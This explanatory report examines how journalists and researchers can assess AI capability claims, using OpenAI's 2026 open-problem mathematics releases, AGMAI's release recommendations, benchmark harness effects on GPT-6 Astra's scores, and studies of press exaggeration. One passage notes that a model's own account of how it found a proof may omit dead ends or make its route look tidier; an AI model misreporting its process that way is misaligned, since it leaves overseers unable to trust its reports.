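Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. So about 4% of the 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed.

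The 217 are good evidence, because a maintainer who changes the code has normally agreed that something was wrong with it, and outsiders can find the change in the project's history. The rest are mostly undecided. Some may be false alarms or duplicates, and many may be waiting for a maintainer with time to look, so 4% is not the share of reports that were right. VulnCheck's criticism is fair on a different point, because users are no safer until somebody repairs the program. The number of fixes is therefore a better measure of the benefit so far than the number of flaws found.

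### What each check takes

| Output | Check | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of RSA-896 | Multiply them | Under a second on an ordinary computer |
| 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Compile it, compare the statement, run several checkers | One day for the community to certify it; under four minutes for the fastest checker, with 64 threads and about 50 GB of memory |
| 76,000-line version of that proof | Run Comparator with six kernels | Five hours |
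| Statement of a theorem in Lean | An expert reads the definitions | Usually easy if Mathlib has every term; over 10,000 lines of definitions for the Hodge conjecture |
| Written proof published beside Lean code | Compare the two step by step | Slow expert work, even with an AI model pointing out mismatches |
| Proof in mathematical physics (Yang–Mills) | Five outside experts examine it | Accepted the month after its release |
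| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Run the Lean proof, or find another proof | Days until simpler proofs appeared |
| Software flaw | The maintainer reproduces and repairs it | Depends on the maintainer; 217 of 5,083 flaws in Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed |

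## What does a correct result leave unknown about the model that produced it?

A correct proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't confirm the accompanying claims about how it was produced, such as how many attempts the model made or how much help it had.

Suppose two labs publish the same proof. The first lab's model finds it on every try. The second lab's model has a 5% chance on each try, and the staff run it 20 times, which gives them a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both labs can truthfully announce that a single prompt produced the proof. But a customer who pays for one attempt at an equally hard problem will probably get a proof only from the first model.

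Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results on open problems an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. This conclusion depends on only one claim about how the results were produced, that an AI model did most of the work, and sometimes the output itself supports that claim. In October 2026 OpenAI posted papers on hundreds of open problems at once, and its staff are very unlikely to have secretly solved them by hand. But the number of papers doesn't show how often the model failed.

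### Ten set problems and ten chosen ones

OpenAI's 2026 releases differed in what they disclosed about how the results were produced. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, the set of ten unpublished research problems on which Jakub Pachocki had reported at least six likely successes. Outside mathematicians had chosen the problems, so the total number was public. But *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) disclosed that, for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts, and that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. The five answers that OpenAI finally counted as likely correct therefore reflect both the model's work and the judgment of the people who chose among its attempts.

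For the ten results of 1 August, OpenAI chose the problems itself and called them "a selection". According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. That is a normal way to write a paper, but it means the manuscripts are not the model's raw output.

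OpenAI also published a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", as Willison (2026) noted, based on reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. Such a reconstruction can help a mathematician understand a proof, but it is weak evidence of how the model found it. The model may have left out dead ends or made its route look tidier than it was, and readers cannot check the account against the original reasoning. The only figure in circulation about the failures was the rumor of 500 attempts.

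### More than 100 results without the proofs

On 21 September OpenAI announced that it had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics" besides the Navier–Stokes problem. The company said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was discussing how to inform the field. It did not publish the results with the announcement.

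For the next 15 days, readers could not check the results or how the model had produced them. They had some reason to take the claim seriously, because OpenAI had already published checkable proofs from this model and an earlier one. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether "resolved" meant a complete solution or an important special case, or whether the hundred problems included famous ones or were mostly minor.

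The September count of "more than 100" problems now looks modest. OpenAI's October release contained about 156 problems with complete Lean proofs within four days, and more followed. The October count is not an exact test of the September one, because the model had two more weeks to work.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems to the code-sharing site GitHub, along with some details of how the model had produced them. OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

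OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individuals. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. They point out that an average this low rules out large groups of agents like the 10,000 that OpenAI reported using on Navier–Stokes, an effort that TechSpot says cost millions of dollars.

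The average does not apply to the most celebrated result in the release, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI disclosed that it did not use its standard procedure for this result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the proof needed far more than three hours. So a report that the model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "from one prompt, in three hours" would state a true theorem but describe how it was produced using claims that OpenAI made about other results.

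Claims about how the model produced its results are hard to examine in detail because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, or 2.7% of the total. A prompt can be one sentence stating the problem or several pages suggesting which methods to try. The ten published prompts show how much guidance the model received in those cases, but they may not be typical if OpenAI picked its best examples.

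Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawn papers and the 14 repaired ones make up 2.4% of the 722, but that figure covers only four days, and some of the papers are very long, such as the 199-page one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

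One error can affect several papers because many rely on one another. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, and the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. A complete Lean proof removes this worry because the computer checks every result that the theorem relies on.

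The share of results with Lean proofs grew after the release. Leech and colleagues counted complete proofs for 42% of the problems on 10 October, and OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. Kevin Buzzard's counts from 12 November imply that the main theorem appears in the code for about 252 results.

### A success rate of 9.3%, or 5.9%, or 45%

The 372 problems are 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results, which would make the success rate 9.4%, and subtracting the three withdrawn papers would hardly change it. The rate depends much more on what counts as a success.

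By OpenAI's own account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's account | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last row is a minimum. A written proof without Lean code may be correct, and OpenAI has since added more code. If each of the 252 results in November belonged to a different problem, the share would be 6.3%.

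Even the lowest of these figures is remarkable, because the problems were open and a mathematician might spend years on one and fail. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive", but they contrast it with the 45% rate from OpenAI's earlier announcement, citing a 23 September post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer for the earlier figure. Taken at face value, the model's success rate had fallen by four fifths in two weeks.

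A model's success rate can fall without the model becoming worse, if fewer of the problems suit its methods. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems that suit its methods and 5% of the rest. On a list of 1,000 problems, 730 of which suit it, it will solve about 438 of those and 14 of the others, for a rate of 45%. On another list of 1,000, only 80 of which suit it, it will solve about 48 of those and 46 of the others, for a rate of 9.4%. Somebody who knew only the two rates would think the model had become much worse.

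A lab is likely to start with problems that its mathematicians think are promising, then try everything it can find if those go well. If the 45% referred to the hundred or so problems OpenAI had announced in September, the model would have tried about 220 problems by then. If those problems were also part of the October total, the model would have solved about 270 of the remaining 3,780, or 7%. Both assumptions are guesses, but they show how a longer list can lower the success rate while the number of solved problems rises.

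The rate may also have dropped because OpenAI used more computing power on each problem in September than in October. A reader therefore can't conclude from the two rates that the model got worse or that the first figure was inflated. To compare them, the reader would need both lists and the amount of computing power used on each problem.

Failed attempts also add to the cost. If the three hours of ChatGPT Pro are an average for successful results only, and failed attempts took about as long, then each result required nearly 11 attempts and about 32 hours. At the prices Leech and colleagues give, that is roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per solved problem instead of $100 to $1,000, which is still cheap for a research result in mathematics. The higher range matters to someone planning to attack a new list of problems, because they have to pay for the failures too.

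### What the advisory group asked for

Mathematicians were already worrying about such questions in June, when the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warned that fast-moving AI was making it harder to maintain traditional standards of correctness, transparency and independent verification. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed a later open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

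OpenAI responded to the letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, called the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Ravi Vakil and Edward Witten. AGMAI states that its members accept no payment for the work and have no power over any company's decisions.

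In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) adds that members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. Hairer also expects the labs to use the group's statements for publicity and acknowledges that they could ignore its advice. A commenter, Jerome Buzzi, doubts that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had wanted to.

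AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like, and asked specifically about OpenAI's announcement of many results without details. It received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, so the result does not measure what mathematicians as a whole think.

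AGMAI's recommendations rest on three principles. Labs that produce significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible. A lab that publishes mathematics nobody yet understands must make sure that people come to understand it, and should help pay for that work. The mathematical community, not the labs, should direct the work.

The group also asked labs, at the top of the document, "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that the wider scientific community cannot use. The other recommendations are for labs that continue to do so.

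| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published them 15 days after announcing the first hundred |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
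| For every result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose them | Published statistics on the problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Included Lean proofs for many results and promised more |
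| Pay for work on human understanding, with existing nonprofit institutions choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI wrote that it had "drawn on" the group's advice. TechSpot paraphrased this as saying that the company had followed the recommendations, though it also reported the one that OpenAI rejected. "Drawn on" is more accurate, because OpenAI fully met few of the requests in the table.

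The two AGMAI requests that matter most for production claims are for the details of every result and an account of the failures. OpenAI gave those details for 2.7% of the results. Its total of 4,000 largely meets the second request and is a clear improvement on August, when it gave no total. But AGMAI asked about problems "of comparable difficulty", and a total doesn't show how many of the 3,628 failures were harder than the problems the model solved.

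OpenAI defended its use of an unreleased model by saying that it wants to give scientists better tools and was working to release this one. It said this made it important to keep testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences. Such testing had already produced the unit-distance disproof in May.

OpenAI's October post omits a good argument for testing unreleased models on open problems. An open problem is one of the few tests whose answer a model is unlikely to have memorized, and testing before release lets a developer learn what a model can do before deciding how to release it. Developers that complied with AGMAI's request would have to rely on problems that people have already solved, or learn about a model's strongest abilities after the public did.

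If labs tried famous problems only with released models, as AGMAI requests, any mathematician could repeat the attempt, and readers would not have to take a company's word for how the result came about. OpenAI's reply doesn't address this advantage. But a lab can provide much of the same benefit while still testing unreleased models, by publishing its prompts and failures. OpenAI's reasons for testing an unreleased model don't justify withholding the prompts for the other 362 results, although it may have other reasons for doing so.

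### Evidence that would support a production claim

The most direct evidence would be complete logs, including each prompt, every attempt with its time and settings, the model's full output and any message from a person. Logs of only the successful runs could show how much help the model had, but not how often it failed. The developer also decides which logs to hand over, so an outside evaluator would want to check for missing runs by comparing the logs with billing or computing records.

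When a list of problems is fixed in advance, a developer can't choose afterward which ones count toward its success rate. Epoch AI fixed a list of 68 significant Erdős problems, which Thomas Bloom selected while they were still open. The statements are already in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. A lab that wants to keep its own list secret could publish a digital fingerprint of the file before it starts. When it later released the list, anyone could confirm that it had not added or dropped a problem.

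The list alone is not enough, because a developer can still vary the number of attempts and the computing time. Epoch AI's related test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, sets those too. Each model gets four runs on every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per run, a web search tool and two programming tools. These limits make the results comparable, but the results may understate what a model can do with higher limits. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result used between 1 million and 20 million tokens.

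Outsiders could also watch the runs. The organizers of the Mathematical Olympiad graded Google's proofs but could not validate how the model had produced them, and an observer in the room could have verified part of that process. For the October results, an observer could draw 100 problems at random from OpenAI's list of 4,000 and watch the model try each one again with web search switched off. If the reported rate was right and the rerun used the same settings, the model should solve about nine, and a result between four and fifteen would be unsurprising. At three hours per problem, the test would take 300 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing and cost perhaps $10,000 to $100,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI reportedly spent on Navier–Stokes.

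The remaining option is to wait until the public can use the model. The August results came from an internal version of Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Anyone with access could then give it the same ten problems.

Such a repeat is hard to interpret. The solutions are now online, so a model with web search may find them, and later models may have seen them in training. The public version may also be weaker than the internal one, as it was with o3. A few failures would be weak evidence against the ability, because they may be bad luck. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time, and it takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. A success would be strong evidence that the ability is real if web search was off and the model was trained before the solution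 appeared.

Outside work on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has so far been done without the model. Leech and colleagues call the proof "replicated", citing an outsider who reran the Lean proof and confirmed it. This repeated the check, but nobody had asked a model to find the proof a second time.

Number theorists went further and figured out how the argument works. Quanta Magazine reports that it relies partly on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had helped develop, and that Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Their reading is good evidence of which earlier work the proof builds on, but it cannot show whether the model chose those techniques itself or a prompt suggested them, or how many other combinations failed first.

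Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the closest thing to a repeat, because it also came from an AI model. It suggests that this kind of discovery does not depend on one company's model or methods. But Anthropic's model was also unreleased, so the public has two developers' accounts of what their models did and cannot run either one. Outsiders have confirmed theorems and explained proofs from the October results, but the reported 9.3% still rests on OpenAI's count.

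## How should journalists and researchers assess and word a new claim?

Most people will only see a figure like OpenAI's 9.3% in the news, and a claim can change before it gets there. Researchers have measured such changes well in health research, because a finding often passes through a journal article, a press release and a news story, and they can compare the wording at each stage.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. They checked whether the releases and stories gave more direct advice than the articles, made stronger causal claims about correlations, or went further in applying animal or cell research to humans. They rated causal wording on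 a seven-point scale that includes, from weaker to stronger, "linked to cancer risk", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". For these claims they rated only the title and first two sentences of a release or story, so a caveat further down did not lower the rating.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, after an exaggerated release | News stories containing it, after other releases | Odds ratio |
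|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Exaggeration was about nine times as likely (86% against 10%), not 56 times. The odds ratio is 56 because it compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Going by these rates, about three quarters of the exaggerated stories followed a release that already contained the exaggeration. In the rest, reporters or someone else added it later.

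The study was correlational. Some journal articles may lead both press officers and reporters to exaggerate in the same way, in which case a more careful release would not fully prevent it. Still, other evidence suggests that reporters get most of their science news from press releases. Exaggerated releases also weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage. Among releases about correlations, 57% of the exaggerated ones led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

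*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found exaggerated causal claims in 28% of university press releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their study. The study may have led universities to exaggerate less, but the samples were small and the drop may have had other causes. Exaggeration in news stories did not fall significantly.

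An AI launch often comes without a peer-reviewed article. Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with one, but a reporter with a launch post may have only the system card to check it against, and the same company wrote both.

### Who gets quoted

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. The other 33% included academics, officials and members of civil society. Some articles called company employees "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

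The 67% comes from one newspaper over three months, and stories about a technology company naturally quote people who work there. It does not show that those people were wrong or that reporters failed to check what they said. An earlier study of 2018 UK coverage found that 33% of sources came from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The two studies counted different things in different countries, so the figures don't show that the industry's share doubled.

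*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a generally cautious tone in three leading US dailies' coverage of AI, which became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also found that North American coverage leans toward warnings, although much of this reflects the negative tone of North American news in general.

A wary article can depend on the developer's claims as much as an enthusiastic one. A reporter who warns that a new model will eliminate office jobs is assuming that the model can do office work, and the evidence for that may be the launch post. Reporters who balance a company's optimism with a critic's pessimism can end up with two opinions about a capability that neither source has tested.

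### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI had sent VentureBeat the launch materials in advance, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a more careful statement from the same briefing. Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model."

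The first reports followed within the hour. According to the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), OpenAI said that the model "Marks The Beginning" of the era, although the article also quotes Brockman's "might". Three days later, the summary in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reported OpenAI as saying that Astra "had crossed the threshold" of AGI. On a scale like the one for health news, the claim had moved from "might" to an unconditional statement. Anyone who then accused OpenAI of lying about having passed a test for AGI would have been responding to the summary's wording rather than Brockman's.

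In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) describes Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like dating the start of the smartphone era, and distinguishes it from a measured finding that a model qualifies as AGI. Nobody can test such a historical claim on launch day, so reporters can quote it as Brockman's opinion and then discuss the model's scores.

The International Business Times headline was about the AGI era, but the article also contained a more useful claim, one that security staff could act on. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step.

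In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) tested the evidence behind the phrase. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 and does not name the harness there. On launch day, the benchmark's owner explained how its two harnesses differ in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses as it plays. The more powerful Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9% score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when Astra's reasoning effort was set to "none".

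After the launch, a comparison spread between Astra's score of 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin pointed out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the two scores came from different tests. She also disclosed that her own outlet, The Next Web, had printed the comparison. The correction took three days and required only a careful reading of a public table.

Her headline goes too far in the other direction. With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37.2 points. Measured in this order, the new model accounts for about 60% of the total gain and the harness for about 40%. The split could be different if the harness were changed first, but checking that would require a score for Sol with the adapter.

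Even the full 99.9% would not settle whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Puzzle games are only a small sample of that work or those skills. But Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, a remarkable result that a story dismissing the launch as hype would have left out.

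Access before the launch affects which stories appear first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but complained that enthusiasts had received an advance look and skeptics had not. Live Science published a more skeptical article five weeks after the launch, for paying members only, so people who follow AI casually probably saw the slogan but not the article.

### What the published guides recommend

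The Columbia Journalism Review published one of the fullest guides for reporters, *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, by a computer scientist and two journalists with experience of investigating AI. The guide recommends finding experts in the field where the tool will be used. Someone who understands therapy, for example, can judge a mental-health product better than its vendor can. When a company claims 95% accuracy, reporters should ask whether the test used realistic cases and whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm. They should also talk to people who use the tool or are affected by it.

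As an example of what can go wrong, the guide cites a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The health-software company Epic released it in 2016, and hundreds of US hospitals used it without any independent validation. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it and found that it worked much worse than advertised, so patients and doctors would have benefited from harder questions when it was released.

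CJR concludes that without real-world validation, journalists "should not believe the company's claims". This is a sound rule for deciding what to print as fact, but a reporter who also used it to decide what to think would ignore useful information, since even the self-interested company in the earlier Bayes example was right 43% of the time. The CJR guide's advice on training data also comes from a time when many AI tools did one job. For a general model, a reporter will usually learn more by asking whether the test questions were in the training data than by asking whether the data represent the population.

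Nieman Lab's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI* anticipated announcements like Brockman's. It argues that AGI has no agreed technical threshold, that a high test score shows only that a model does well on that test, and that reporters should explain how the tests work. It also recommends avoiding words that make a model sound human, arguing that AI systems match patterns and do not reason as people do. Avoiding such words is good advice, but a theory about how models work is a poor guide to what they can do. A reporter who relied on that theory in November might have dismissed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was correct.

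*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the newsletter AI Snake Oil (2025), goes further, arguing that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event". On this view, a reporter should spend little time on whether Astra deserves the label and more on what it can do. The two Astra announcements fit that argument, because a hospital's security team would act on the "Critical" rating but could not act on the slogan.

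Journalists and researchers can assess a new claim with three questions from *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025): what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The brief distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which people can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which they cannot. A claim about intelligence therefore needs much more support than a claim about accuracy at arithmetic.

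The brief uses five kinds of validity to judge whether a test supports a claim. The table applies them to the argument that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows it is AGI.

| Validity | Definition | ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant cases | Poor, because puzzle games leave out most human work |
| Criterion | The score agrees with a known, validated standard | Unavailable, because AGI has no agreed standard |
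| Construct | The test measures the intended ability and little else | Uncertain, because the score also depends heavily on how the harness handles memory |
| External | The result carries over to other settings | Unknown until people try the model on open-ended work |
| Consequential | The evaluation takes account of what happens when people interpret and use the score | Poor if an employer reads 99.9% as a sign that the model can replace staff |

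Salaudeen and colleagues assess the science test GPQA in the same way. They find that it mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It supports a claim about specialized sciences in general less well, because it omits fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It barely supports a claim about general reasoning.

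In practice, the guides differ in what a reporter can publish on the first day. Under CJR's rule, a reporter without validation must either say nothing or express open disbelief. With the HAI method, the reporter can usually publish a smaller claim that the evidence supports. This method is less useful when a company has published a proof or a software patch, because outsiders can check those without a benchmark.

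### The first day

A reporter can complete the following steps in a few hours, and a researcher can use them to decide whether to cite a claim.

1. Find the original statement. Save a copy and work from its exact words, including any notes. OpenAI put caveats on its Astra scores in footnotes, which a press summary can easily drop.

2. Split it into its parts: the result, how the model produced it, how often the model succeeds, and how far the ability extends. Write each on its own line, and mark the ones that the company did not actually assert.

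3. Identify who saw what. Next to each part, put the name of the person who ran the test or watched the work. A spokesperson, an enthusiastic investor and six news sites may all be repeating what one researcher told them.

4. Look for a checkable output. If there is one, find out who has checked it and what the check covered. For a Lean proof, this includes asking whether anyone has compared the formal statement with the theorem in the headline.

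5. Ask the developer for the attempts and settings. Short factual questions are harder to evade: How many times did you run this, and which run produced the number? Did the rival models have the same harness and computing time? Did a person help, or choose among the answers? Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that the exact version of the model, its time and computing limits, the harness and the grading method can all still be changing in the last days before a launch, so ask for all four as they stood when the company ran the test.

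6. Call an expert who can test it. Someone with access can try several tasks that afternoon, which is worth more than a general opinion about AI. Someone without access may still know whether the claim is plausible. When the Dallas Morning News investigated Social Sentinel, a company that claimed to detect students at risk of harming themselves, experts told its reporters that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single social media post.

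7. Record what remains unknown, and put the most important gap in the story. "The company did not say how many problems the model failed to solve" takes one sentence. It is also fairer than a general warning that the claim may be exaggerated, because the company can answer it.

8. Set a date to look again. Outside scores for Muse Wonder took about two weeks, so two weeks is a reasonable default for a public model. For an unreleased one, the date to put in the calendar is its release.

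Reporters with less time should do at least the first three. These would have been enough to catch the error in the post about ten Erdős problems, because the list's owner could explain in a sentence what "open" meant.

### Matching the words to the evidence

The right verb depends on what others have been able to check.

| State of the evidence | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A statement without an output or test details | "The company says" | OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 open problems. |
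| A demonstration | "The company showed", with the number of attempts if known | Cognition showed its agent Devin writing and debugging code in a video. |
| The developer's own test | "Scored X in the company's own test" | Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon in Meta's own test. |
| An outside test | "Scored X", with the tester and the setup | Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, ARC Prize found. |
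| Developer and outside results that differ | Both numbers and any known difference in setup | OpenAI reported over 25% for o3 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version the public received. |
| An output that outsiders have checked | A plain statement of fact | RSA-896 is the product of the two numbers that Stephen Weis published. |
| A proof that a computer has checked, with the right formal statement | "Proved" | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. |
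| A result that its author has taken back | "Withdrew", with the reason | OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. |

Writers can drop an attribution too early or keep it too long. "OpenAI's model has solved 100 open problems" was premature in September. "Alpöge claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis" was reasonable for a few hours on 20 November, but misleading after the Lean community had certified the proof, because it implied that the result was still in doubt. "Claims" also sounds more suspicious than "says", so a writer should have a reason for choosing it.

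One sentence may need two levels of certainty. A report on RSA-896 can give the factors as fact, but it should attribute to Weis the statement that he found them with Claude.

Tense also matters. "The robot packed the parts" only describes what happened, while "the robot can pack parts" implies that it will do so again, which needs a success rate to support it. Headline writers tend to prefer "can" because it is short and sounds newsworthy.

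### Protein designs and a packing robot

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, a job scientists usually give to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding (sticking to a chosen molecule) across five targets. Binding is an early step toward some drugs. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

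The word "intrinsic" in OpenAI's title needs care because specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. If they removed weak designs before the laboratory tests, the 11% is the success rate of only the designs that remained, and the rate for everything GPT-6.2 proposed would probably be lower. To measure the general model's contribution, researchers would have to run the specialized models alone on the same five targets.

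An average over five targets can also hide large differences. Suppose a laboratory tested 100 designs for each target. Eleven successes on every target would give an average success rate of 11%, and so would 51 successes on an easy target and one on each of the other four.

A headline such as "AI can now design drugs" would greatly overstate the result of a binding test, which does not show whether a protein is safe or treats anything. But describing the success rate as "only 11%" would also be unfair. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰), which could be very useful to a biologist who needs one good starting point.

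A reporter could reasonably write, "OpenAI says about 11% of the proteins designed with its GPT-6.2 model stuck to their targets in laboratory tests, with help from specialized biology models in producing and choosing the designs." Reporters could drop "OpenAI says" once an independent laboratory has made the proteins from their sequences and reproduced the binding results, which doesn't require access to the model.

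Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model on 10 November, in a post of the same name. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The claim is stronger because a real production line is a harder and more relevant setting than a laboratory table. Mercedes-Benz is an obvious second source, but it is not neutral because it was a partner in the trial.

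Journalists and researchers should first establish what counted as one success. If the robot succeeds with 96% of single parts, and failures are independent, it will fill a box of ten without an error only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If the 96% refers to whole boxes of ten, the robot handles about 99.6% of parts correctly.

A success rate is more precise when it is based on more attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 99% for 48 successes in 50 attempts, and from about 95% to 97% for 960 in 1,000. A reporter should also ask how fast the robot worked compared with a person, whether staff stepped in after a failure, and whether the trial included parts the robot had not handled before.

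Until those answers are available, a journalist or researcher could write, "In a proof-of-concept trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success, according to Google DeepMind." This sentence includes the setting, the task and the source, all of which "Robots can now do factory work" leaves out.

### Citing pages that change

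Researchers have more time than reporters, but they also need sources that don't change, and OpenAI's Astra post changed on launch day. Forlini found that the Internet Archive's copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while the copy from 5:20 p.m. gave 2%. By the following evening, the live page was back to 4.2%. A researcher who had copied the 2% figure and linked to the live page would then appear to have understated the rate by about half.

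Journalists who received an embargoed draft had yet another version, which gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% with the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher-scoring setting. Readers could have known for certain if the page had listed its changes.

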